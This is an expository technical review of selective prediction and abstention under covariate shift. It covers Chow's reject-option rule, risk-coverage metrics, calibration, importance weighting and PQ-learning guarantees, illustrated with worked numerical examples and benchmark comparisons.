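# Selective prediction and abstention under covariate shift: reject-option rules, Venn-Abers predictors and weighted split conformal prediction

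## Abstention, its cost, and covariate shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. An ordinary classifier always returns a label, even when its best guess is barely better than chance. Selective prediction lets it decline instead. A declined case usually goes to a person, a second model or a further test, each of which takes time or money, so the system's operator has to decide how many unanswered cases to accept for each error avoided. Researchers have studied this question since at least 1970, mostly under the name "classification with a reject option".

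*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover its label from the recorded features, often because the same features occur with different labels. More data of the same kind will not help. A novel input looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate and may do so with great confidence. A system moved to a new site can receive more ambiguous inputs, more novel ones, or both.

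### What an abstention costs

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) represents a classifier that may abstain as a pair of functions (f, g). The function f gives the label, and g(x) is 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. If the classifier outputs a probability for each label, the confidence score is often the largest of these probabilities.

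Take a system with two classes, 0 and 1, whose inputs fall into three groups. An input from group A belongs to class 1 with probability 0.98, one from group B with probability 0.85, and one from group C with probability 0.60. Class 1 is the best guess in every group, and it is wrong with probability 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40 respectively. No cleverer model would improve on these figures as long as the group is all it can see. Suppose 70% of inputs come from A, 20% from B and 10% from C. A system that always answers then has an error rate of

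0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

If the system answers only in group A, its answer rate (the share of inputs it answers) is 70% and its selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) is 2%. The two figures need to be read together, because a system can often lower its selective risk by answering almost no inputs. If it answers none, selective risk is zero divided by zero. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of systems that abstain, sets the risk to infinity in that case, so a system that refuses every input can never be certified.

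Expected cost puts errors and abstentions on one scale. If a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, then

expected cost = P(wrong answer) + c × P(abstention).

The average loss per input equals the answer rate times the selective risk, plus c times the share of inputs left unanswered. With c = 0.2, an abstention counts a fifth as much as an error. Answering only in group A then gives an average loss of 0.014 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.074, compared with 0.084 for always answering and 0.2 for never answering.

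Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost c is hard to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different physical units. A hospital, for example, might measure errors in missed tumours and abstentions in radiologists' hours. A designer who cannot set c can instead cap the selective risk and maximise the answer rate, or fix a minimum answer rate and minimise the selective risk.

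### Calibration data and the two meanings of "coverage"

The designer of a real system has to estimate how far to trust the model's confidence, because numbers such as 0.98, 0.85 and 0.60 are not given. This requires a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training. To reach an answer rate of 70%, for example, the designer can set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the confidence values in the calibration set. Ruggieri and Pugnana warn against reusing the training data for this, because the confidence function may overfit that data.

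Applying a threshold from the calibration set to the next input requires an assumption, usually exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though the cards are not independent. If n calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, and each gets a score for how unusual it looks, then, barring ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. This is enough to prove guarantees without any assumption about the model's quality.

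One such guarantee concerns prediction sets, which are sets of labels returned in place of a single label. The usual aim is for the set to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks α, so α = 0.1 gives a target of 90%. This probability is an average over all inputs, so a method can meet the target overall and still fall far short of it in group C.

The literature on prediction sets calls this probability "coverage", while work on selective classification uses the same word for the share of inputs answered. Both usages now appear together. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses the term "selective coverage" to distinguish the share of inputs answered from the guarantee on its prediction intervals.

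*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports coverage for both conformal and selective prediction, but coverage measures different things in each, so the method with the higher percentage is not necessarily better. On MASSIVE, a dataset of queries sorted by the user's intent, both methods were run at α = 0.10. The conformal sets contained the true intent 90.4% of the time and held 1.67 intents on average, so many queries got several candidates. The selective system answered 94.0% of queries with one intent each, under a guaranteed error rate of 6.3%. On another dataset, with 20 classes and α = 0.20, the conformal sets averaged 4.77 classes, which may satisfy the guarantee but leaves the user to choose among several classes.

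To avoid confusion, this section uses "answer rate" for the share of inputs answered and "set coverage" for the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. In the two-class example, a system that returns {0, 1} for every input has a set coverage of 100% but never narrows its prediction to one label.

A guarantee on set coverage does not become a guarantee on selective risk when the system answers only if the set contains a single label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that overall coverage was very close to its target, but that coverage varied considerably with set size. Single-label sets had coverage above the target in that study, but the conformal guarantee does not apply to them separately, and their coverage could fall below the target on other data.

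### When the inputs change

The three-group system now moves to a new site, where group A makes up only 20% of inputs, B 30% and C 50%. The distribution of labels within each group is unchanged. The source is the distribution of the calibration data, and the target is the distribution of the data the system is used on.

| Group | Probability of class 1 | Error if answered | Source share | Target share | Weight w(x) |
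|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 70% | 20% | 0.286 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Always answering now gives an error rate of

0.20 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.249, or 24.9%.

That is about three times the source figure, although no group has become harder. At c = 0.2, the change also makes answering every input worse than abstaining on every input, with a loss of 0.249 per input compared with 0.2.

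Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X differs between source and target, while the distribution of the label Y given X stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) takes this definition from a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. An example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the images look different but the labels mean the same thing.

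Under conditional shift, the distribution of the label given the input changes. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies one example, facts about who holds an office. The correct answer to "Who heads the Bank of England?" changes with each handover, even though the wording stays the same and people may ask it just as often. In a calibration set from before the handover, the question's label is now wrong, and reweighting the old cases cannot correct it.

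Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in average error in the same way. Let e(x) be the probability of error at input x. The covariate part is the average of the source e(x) over target inputs minus its average over source inputs. The outcome part is the average change in e(x) from source to target, over target inputs. In the three-group example, the covariate part is 0.249 − 0.084 = 0.165 and the outcome part is zero. If the probability of class 1 in group C had also fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, the outcome part would be 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the target error rate would be 29.9%.

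Real moves rarely involve only one kind of shift. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska census data and applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and their tests showed that both kinds of shift contributed. A model of hospital readmissions lost 6.1% when it was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, again because of both kinds. The number of emergency-department visits stood out among the variables, and it turned out that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup, so some of the apparent difference between the populations came from a data-processing error.

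The kind of shift also depends on which features the system records. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a case where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. Hospital admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients, which disrupted models that predicted bed occupancy. If a model had recorded each patient's risk, much of that change would have appeared in its inputs. Similarly, if the group is deleted from the data in the three-group example, all inputs look alike, and the probability of class 1 falls from 91.6% on the source to 75.1% on the target. The pure covariate shift has become a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. The assumption that this distribution stays the same therefore applies to a particular set of features, and a designer can break it by removing one.

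The example is generous in that its system is given each group's error probability, so it can still identify C as the risky group after the move. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested trained models on corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given answer rate fell further below what a perfect ordering of the inputs would have achieved. The models became worse at identifying which inputs were easy, which they need to do to abstain well.

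### Importance weights and overlap

Covariate shift also breaks exchangeability. The probability of drawing a calibration case from A in the source and a test case from C in the target is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The probability of drawing the calibration case from C and the test case from A is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal, so a guarantee that rests on it no longer applies.

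The standard repair is the importance weight w(x), the target density of input x divided by its source density. For groups it is simply one share over the other: 0.20/0.70 = 0.286 for A, 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for B and 0.50/0.10 = 5 for C. Each source case from group C has to stand in for five target cases, while a case from A counts for less than a third of one. Kimura and Hino give the identity behind this. Under covariate shift, the average of w(x) times the loss over the source equals the plain average of the loss over the target, because the source density cancels. In the example,

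0.70 × 0.286 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 1.5 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.249,

which recovers the target error rate from source labels alone. The calculation needs the target's inputs, to work out the weights, but not one target label.

Weighting does need overlap, meaning that every region where the target has inputs also has source inputs. If the source had no cases from group C, the weight there would be 0.50 divided by zero, and half of the target would have no labelled counterpart. The cartoon cats come close to this, because a training set of only photographs has no examples to weight up, even if the covariate-shift assumption holds.

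Overlap can also hold but be of little practical use. If group C had made up 0.1% of the source, its weight would be finite, at 500, but one labelled case in a thousand would have to represent half of the target. *Certify or Refuse* therefore also assumes an upper bound on the weights; in the three-group example, a bound of 5 would be enough.

Even with the right weights, a designer has to choose what the system returns. A reject-option threshold returns either one label or an abstention. The classic example is Chow's rule, which returns a label when the probability of error is below c. A Venn-Abers predictor returns two probabilities of class 1, p0 and p1, computed by assuming that the new input's label is 0 and 1 respectively. Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels, which with two classes can be {0}, {1}, {0, 1} or the empty set.

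## Reject-option rules and the price of abstaining

### Chow's rule

Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's label for input x is wrong. Answering x has an expected cost of r(x), and abstaining costs c. Neither amount depends on what the system does with any other input, so the total is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option each time:

answer x if r(x) < c; abstain if r(x) > c.

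If r(x) equals c, it makes no difference whether the system answers or abstains. The best label is the most probable one, so r(x) is 1 minus the largest class probability, and the system answers when that probability is above 1 − c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the same input-by-input proof for a general loss function, replacing the error probability with the expected loss at x.

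At c = 0.2, the three-group system answers in groups A and B, where the error probabilities are 0.02 and 0.15, and abstains in group C, where it is 0.40. On the source mix, this gives an answer rate of 90%, and

selective risk = (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.90 = 0.049, or 4.9%

expected cost = 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.064.

Always answering has an expected loss of 0.084, and answering only in group A has an expected loss of 0.074. Answering in B as well lowers the loss further, even though it raises the selective risk from 2% to 4.9%, because errors in B add an average loss of 0.15 per case, less than the 0.2 loss for abstaining.

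With two classes, the rule splits the probability of class 1 into three ranges. As stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), it returns class 1 above 1 − c, returns class 0 below c, and abstains in between. At c = 0.2, the system abstains from 0.2 to 0.8. It returns class 1 at both 0.88 and 0.96, so the probability estimate does not have to be precise enough to distinguish them. If c is above 0.5, the middle range disappears, because the more probable of two labels is wrong at most half the time. With more than two classes, the most probable label can be wrong more often than that, so abstaining may still be the better choice.

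The rule is named after Chi-Keung Chow, who proposed a reject option in a 1957 paper on character recognition and analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970. According to Franc and colleagues, the 1970 paper gives the optimal rule for a known distribution and proves that the error and rejection rates change monotonically with c, with a higher c giving fewer abstentions and more errors. Chow gave every error the same weight, and later authors extended the analysis to unequal weights.

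Unequal penalties matter for language models because the same model may get an algebra exercise and a question about a drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong answer as −L and a refusal of an answerable question as −R, where L varies by question. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L if it answers, so it should answer when p is at least (L − R)/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with c = (1 + R)/(1 + L). *UtilityBench* sets R to 2, so the model should answer a question with L = 14 (c = 0.2) when p is at least 0.8, and one with L = 29 (c = 0.1) when p is at least 0.9.

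### A price, a cap or a floor

Chow's rule minimises expected cost for a given price c. A designer without a price can instead cap selective risk and maximise the answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that one form of rule solves all three problems. The system picks the most probable label, answers when r(x) is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. Suppose a system answers some inputs from group C while abstaining on an equal share of inputs from group B. If it answers the B inputs instead of the C inputs, its answer rate stays the same and it makes 0.25 fewer errors per swapped input. It should therefore answer inputs in order of increasing r(x), and the price or constraint only determines where it stops. The argument also works for a mediocre classifier, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own error probability.

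With a cap on selective risk or a floor on the answer rate, the stopping point can fall in the middle of a group. Suppose the cap is 3%. Each input in group A has a risk 0.01 below the cap, which gives 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 of slack. Each input in group B has a risk 0.12 above the cap, so answering all of them would use 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024. The system can therefore answer 0.007/0.024, or about 29%, of group B. It has to choose that 29% at random because all inputs in B look equally risky. A floor of 80% on the answer rate similarly requires it to answer a random half of B.

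| Requirement | Threshold on r(x) | Share of B answered | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention costs 0.2 | 0.20 | 100% | 90% | 4.9% |
| Selective risk at most 3% | 0.15 | 29% | 75.8% | 3.0% |
| Answer rate at least 80% | 0.15 | 50% | 80% | 3.6% |

Without randomisation, the 3% cap would let the system answer only group A, for an answer rate of 70%. The 80% floor would force it to answer all of B as well, raising the selective risk to 4.9%. Randomisation is never necessary when abstaining has a price, because an input exactly at the threshold has the same expected loss whether the system answers or abstains. It also makes no difference when r(x) varies so finely that almost no inputs fall exactly at the threshold. Where it does matter, the system can answer one of two identical inputs and abstain on the other, which an operator may find hard to defend.

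The threshold under the 3% cap is 0.15, five times the cap. The cap applies to the average over answered inputs, so a system that answered only where r(x) was below 0.03 would abstain more often than the cap requires. A designer who sets this cap is implicitly assigning a loss of 0.15 to each abstention. Unlike Chow's threshold, this one depends on the mix of inputs, so a shift in that mix can change it.

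### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A designer who has not chosen a threshold can plot selective risk against answer rate at every threshold. Researchers call this plot the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answer rate. In the three-group example, selective risk is 2% up to an answer rate of 70%, then rises to 4.9% at 90% and 8.4% at 100%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. On n test cases, it is the average of n error rates, one for each i from 1 to n, each measured on the i cases where the model is most confident. Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the expected selective risk if the target answer rate is picked at random. For the three-group example, it is 0.028.

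Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at rank k counts towards the error rate of every top-i group from i = k onwards, so its total weight is 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. With 20 cases, an error has a weight of 3.60 at rank 1, 2.60 at rank 2 and 0.05 at rank 20. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC in an equivalent form.

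As a result, a system can be less accurate and worse at ranking its errors, yet have the better AURC. Here are two systems with 20 predictions each:

| System | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | Chance that a correct answer outranks an error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| Y | 8, 9, 10 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.133 | 0.090 |

Lower is better for both areas. AUGRC, in the last column, is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, whereas selective risk is the share of answered inputs. The denominator stays at n throughout, so the weight of an error falls in equal steps from rank 1 to rank n. If a is the accuracy on all inputs and AUROC is the chance that a correct answer outranks an error, then

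AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers it. For the three-group example it is 0.017.

In 2024, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, AURC put one method ahead of another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. This happened because of a few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

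A user may still want AURC's weight on confident errors. Someone who plans to answer only the seven most confident cases would make no errors with system Y and one with system X. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps an AURC-based metric because it focuses mainly on low answer rates, though the resulting rankings agreed closely with those from AUGRC, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC adds no separate check to AUROC when comparing two confidence scores for the same predictions. Both scores share the same accuracy, so it follows from AUGRC's formula that the two metrics rank them in the same order.

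A designer who knows c, the loss per abstention, does not need AURC or AUGRC, which average over many thresholds that the operator will never use. Expected loss is generalized risk plus c times the abstention rate, so the designer only needs the point that minimizes this sum on the curve of generalized risk against answer rate. The slope of that curve is the error probability of the next input to be answered, which in the example is 0.02, then 0.15, then 0.40. The best point is where the slope rises past c, which for c = 0.2 is at an answer rate of 90%.

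### When the probabilities are estimates

The analysis so far assumes that r(x) is known exactly, but a real system has to estimate it, usually as 1 minus the model's largest class probability. Errors in that estimate carry over to Chow's rule. Suppose an overconfident model reports largest class probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 for groups A, B and C, where the true probabilities of being correct are 0.98, 0.85 and 0.60. At c = 0.2 the system now answers in group C too, because the estimated error probability there is only 0.15. Its expected loss rises from 0.064 to 0.084, the same as if it had no option to abstain.

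The model still ranks the groups correctly. A designer with a large calibration set can try different thresholds on the reported confidence and measure the cost of each. Any threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 separates C from B and brings the cost back to 0.064. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it is lower for x than for x′ whenever r(x) is lower than r(x′), and show that such a score is enough to build the optimal rule for a price, a cap or a floor. A threshold chosen from a finite calibration set is an estimate, though binomial bounds can certify its error rate.

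The opposite failure, in which confidence is calibrated but doesn't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, is harder to repair. A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns confidence t, a share t of its answers is correct. A model that assigns 0.916 to every input in the three-group example is perfectly calibrated, since 91.6% of its answers are correct. But its confidence doesn't distinguish group C from group A, so the system can only answer everything, abstain on everything or abstain at random. The malware study likewise notes that expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, can be zero for a score that is useless for abstention.

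Recalibration often does little for selective prediction. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* shows that a correction which preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of answered inputs at any given answer rate. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes, it improved calibration for three network architectures but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it reordered the inputs. Histogram binning, which replaces all scores in a range with one value, can worsen selective performance by creating ties between inputs that originally had different scores.

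The same paper compares systems to a perfect ordering, which answers every case the model gets right before any it gets wrong. It splits the gap into label noise, limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect training and shift. At an answer rate of 90%, the gap for the three-group system is 4.9 percentage points. No score based on the group alone could order the inputs better, so the whole gap is label noise. A large gap therefore does not prove that a better confidence score exists.

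Ranking inputs correctly by confidence is enough only when one threshold applies to every input. When the seriousness of an error varies between inputs, as in UtilityBench, the threshold varies too, so the probabilities need to be accurate. Researchers rarely check both the ranking and the probabilities. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that studies of calibration usually omit risk-coverage analysis, while studies of selective prediction rarely check whether the confidences are numerically accurate.

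### Training a model to abstain

A designer can build abstention into training instead of adding a threshold afterwards. Minimising the expected cost directly is computationally infeasible, so researchers use surrogate losses, which are easier to minimise and lead to the same rule under suitable conditions. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. For two classes at c = 0.2, they train one classifier to return class 1 only when the probability of class 1 is above 0.8, and another to return class 1 when it is above 0.2. They get these two cut-offs by weighting false positives and false negatives differently. The system abstains unless the classifiers agree.

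Other methods train the classifier and the rejector together. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes several. Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" output to the ordinary classes and a setting that controls how attractive abstaining is. SelectiveNet has one output layer for the label and another that scores whether to answer, and its training loss includes a penalty when the answer rate falls below a target. Loss regression, one of two methods from Franc and colleagues, instead leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model to predict its errors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction converges to r(x).

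Methods that fix c during training need retraining whenever c changes, whereas a confidence score added to a trained classifier only needs a new threshold.

### What benchmarks have found

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets (20 image and 24 tabular) at seven target answer rates from 70% to 99%. They divided each selective error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement on that guess. The results are from 2024, but few comparisons have been as broad.

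| Method | Two classes, 99% target | Two classes, 70% target | More classes, 99% target | More classes, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average top probability | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, top probability | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Loss regression | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble had the best average rank at every target, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable at the top. Loss regression gained nothing from abstaining on the datasets with more than two classes, despite its theoretical guarantee. Its classifier was trained on only half the training data, because the other half was needed to learn where that classifier fails. Deep Gamblers did worst on two-class data, at 0.615 for the 99% target.

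In the benchmark, many methods also abstained disproportionately often on the rarer class, an effect that average error rates don't show. On seven datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of cases, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved its share among answered inputs at the 70% target. In a screening system where the rare class is the disease, the reported error rate would then be measured mostly on healthy patients.

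Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) also found little advantage in complicated methods when they benchmarked selective prediction in *probly*. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 image classes, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in different ways, so the researchers credited the way the underlying ensembles were built. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a measure of its own uncertainty, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

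Lei and colleagues assembled 15,000 questions for current language models. Half are answerable, and half call for a refusal because information is missing or a premise is false. Language-model judges compared the questions four at a time to estimate how serious an error on each would be. To score a model, the benchmark replaces its least confident responses with abstentions, averages the resulting value over every possible cut-off, and rescales the average so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best.

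Of 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest at 0.823, although it answered only 61.7% of the answerable questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of them correctly but scored 0.730, because it refused only 62.4% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 91.9% for Gemini. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning on, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, but its rate of correct refusals fell from 82.1% to 57.6% and its score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

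These scores depend on the mix of questions, and models that rarely refuse would score better on a set with fewer unanswerable ones. The main comparison used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, because confidence estimates were hard to obtain through the models' public interfaces. It therefore measures the models' built-in tendency to refuse and does not show how well a tuned confidence threshold would perform.

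## Reject-option rules when the inputs shift

Chow's rule compares the error probability r(x) with the abstention cost c. Covariate shift changes neither, so the rule makes the same decision about x on the target as on the source, and a designer who knows r(x) exactly has nothing to adjust. Overall rates, such as the abstention rate, still change because they average over a different mix of inputs. At c = 0.2, the three-group system still answers in A and B and abstains in C, but C grows from 10% to 50% of inputs, so the abstention rate rises from 10% to 50%.

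| Chow's rule at c = 0.2 | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 90% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Expected cost | 0.064 | 0.149 |

Selective risk doubles because group B makes up 60% of the answered inputs on the target, compared with 22% on the source. The cost of 0.149 is still the lowest available on the target, compared with 0.164 for answering only in group A, 0.2 for abstaining on everything and 0.249 for answering everything.

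A cap on selective risk fares worse. Suppose the designer sets the cap at 5% and picks a threshold on the source that lets the system answer all of A and B, with a selective risk of 4.9%. On the target, the same threshold gives a risk of 9.8%. Answering only in A would give a risk of 2% and an answer rate of 20%. A's risk is 3 percentage points below the cap, which leaves 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 of slack. B's risk is 10 points above the cap, so answering all of B would use 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030. The system can therefore also answer a random fifth of B, which raises its answer rate to 26%, about half of what Chow's rule allows.

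A floor on the answer rate fails in the same way, but it is easier to repair because the designer only has to count how many unlabelled target inputs pass each threshold. Repairing a cap on the error rate also requires estimating error rates on the target, which means collecting target labels or applying importance weights to the source labels.

### Where the probabilities go wrong

A real system's estimate of r(x) is usually least reliable where the source has few cases. Suppose a calibration set of 100 cases includes ten from group C, and the designer estimates C's error probability from those ten. There is about a 5% chance that the ten include at most one error, in which case the estimate falls below 0.2 and the system starts answering cases from C.

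On the source, this mistake adds 0.02 to the expected cost, as it did for the overconfident model in the previous section. On the target it adds 0.50 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is five times as much because C's importance weight is five. The shift therefore makes mistakes add more to the expected cost in the groups where the source provides the least evidence. Training to minimise average loss on the source has a similar bias, since getting a rare group right reduces that loss only slightly. Where the source has no cases, the model has to extrapolate.

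In an early demonstration, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. Kamath (2020) explains in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* that the model's top probability was lower on average for the unfamiliar questions but still overstated the chance of a correct answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang then trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, using held-out SQuAD questions and some unfamiliar questions from a dataset other than the one being tested. This raised the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. It helped most when the second model's training questions and the test questions came with similar passages.

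### Selecting by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for a better confidence score by treating abstention as a hypothesis test of whether the classifier is right or wrong on each input. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) accepts the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of correct ones. Any increasing function of the ratio works equally well because it ranks the inputs in the same order.

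Bayes' rule connects this ratio to Chow's rule:

p_c(x)/p_w(x) = (1 − r(x))/r(x) × P(wrong)/P(correct).

The density of x cancels, so covariate shift changes only the last factor, which is the same for every input. In the three-group example, the ratios for A, B and C are 4.5, 0.52 and 0.14 on the source, and 16, 1.9 and 0.50 on the target. The order is the same, but a threshold of 1 admits only A on the source and both A and B on the target. The lemma justifies the ordering, but the designer still has to choose the threshold.

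Heng and Soh show that two existing scores are optimal in this sense under certain assumptions. The largest class probability is optimal if it is calibrated. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) proposed the other score in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. It is the gap between the two largest logits, the raw class scores that the model converts to probabilities. This gap is optimal if the largest class probability is calibrated and the classes outside the top two have negligible probability. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same constant, so it cannot change the order in which inputs are ranked by their gaps.

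Their own scores add distance from the training data:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training data and separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Represent each case by its features, the numbers in one of the network's last layers.
3. For a new input, find the k nearest neighbours in each group and average the logarithms of their distances.
4. Subtract the average for the "right" group from the average for the "wrong" group. A high score means that the input lies closer to cases the classifier handled correctly.
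5. Add the logit gap, weighted so that neither part dominates.

Steps 1 to 4 give a score called Δ-KNN. With enough data in both groups, it orders inputs as the likelihood ratio does. A variant, Δ-MDS, replaces the neighbours with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class average relative to the spread of the data. Δ-MDS is optimal if the features follow Gaussian distributions. Both scores are computed from source cases, so their optimality on the target depends on overlap between source and target. In a region with no source cases, both sets of neighbours are far away, and the difference between their distances gives little information about r(x).

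The image tests used ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. Each shifted test set also contained ordinary ImageNet images. One classifier was a version of CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, and the other was EVA, trained on ImageNet labels. For text, Heng and Soh used Amazon reviews and a small language model, DistilBERT. The table gives each score's AURC multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The image columns give the average across ImageNet and the three shifted versions that include all 1,000 classes.

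| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 11.5 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 7.39 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Distance to nearest training cases | 13.1 | 5.56 | 21.3 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 6.43 | 4.00 | 13.8 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit gap | 6.51 | 3.86 | 13.9 |

For CLIP, the best combination cuts the area by 44% compared with the largest probability. About four fifths of that reduction comes from switching to the logit gap. Adding distances then cuts the remaining area by 13% for CLIP and 6% for EVA. On the reviews, the best combination overall, Δ-MDS plus the largest probability, only reaches 13.6.

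The gains are not specific to shift either. With CLIP, Δ-KNN plus the logit gap improves on the largest probability by 56% on ordinary ImageNet and by 25% on the corrupted photographs. The tests also compare orderings over all thresholds, so they do not show whether a threshold chosen on the source would keep the same selective risk on the target.

Combining the logit gap with Δ-KNN requires few labels. On ImageNet, the combination scored 4.81 (lower is better) with about one labelled image per class, about the same as the logit gap alone (4.83), and 3.98 with all the labels. Δ-MDS has to estimate statistics for each class, and its combination with the logit gap scored 10.5 with 1% of the labels, far worse than the logit gap alone.

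### Guarantees for arbitrary shift

A better score comes with no guarantee when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved one that needs no overlap. They assume that the label is a fixed function of the input, the same on source and target, and that this function belongs to a known class. The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. With high probability, it has to keep two rates below a small number ε:

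- the probability, on the target, that the system answers and is wrong;
- the probability, on the source, that the system abstains.

Researchers call this PQ learning, after P for the source and Q for the target. The first rate is the generalized risk, not the selective risk, so if ε is 0.05 and the system answers 10% of target inputs, up to half of its answers could be wrong.

Limiting abstentions on the source looks odd when the system will run on the target. But no learner can promise few abstentions there, because the target may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. What Goldwasser and colleagues can show is that

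target abstention rate ≤ source abstention rate + total variation distance.

When inputs are divided into groups, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' source and target shares. In the example it is (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.5, so a system that abstains on at most 5% of source inputs abstains on at most 55% of target inputs. If source and target have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no information.

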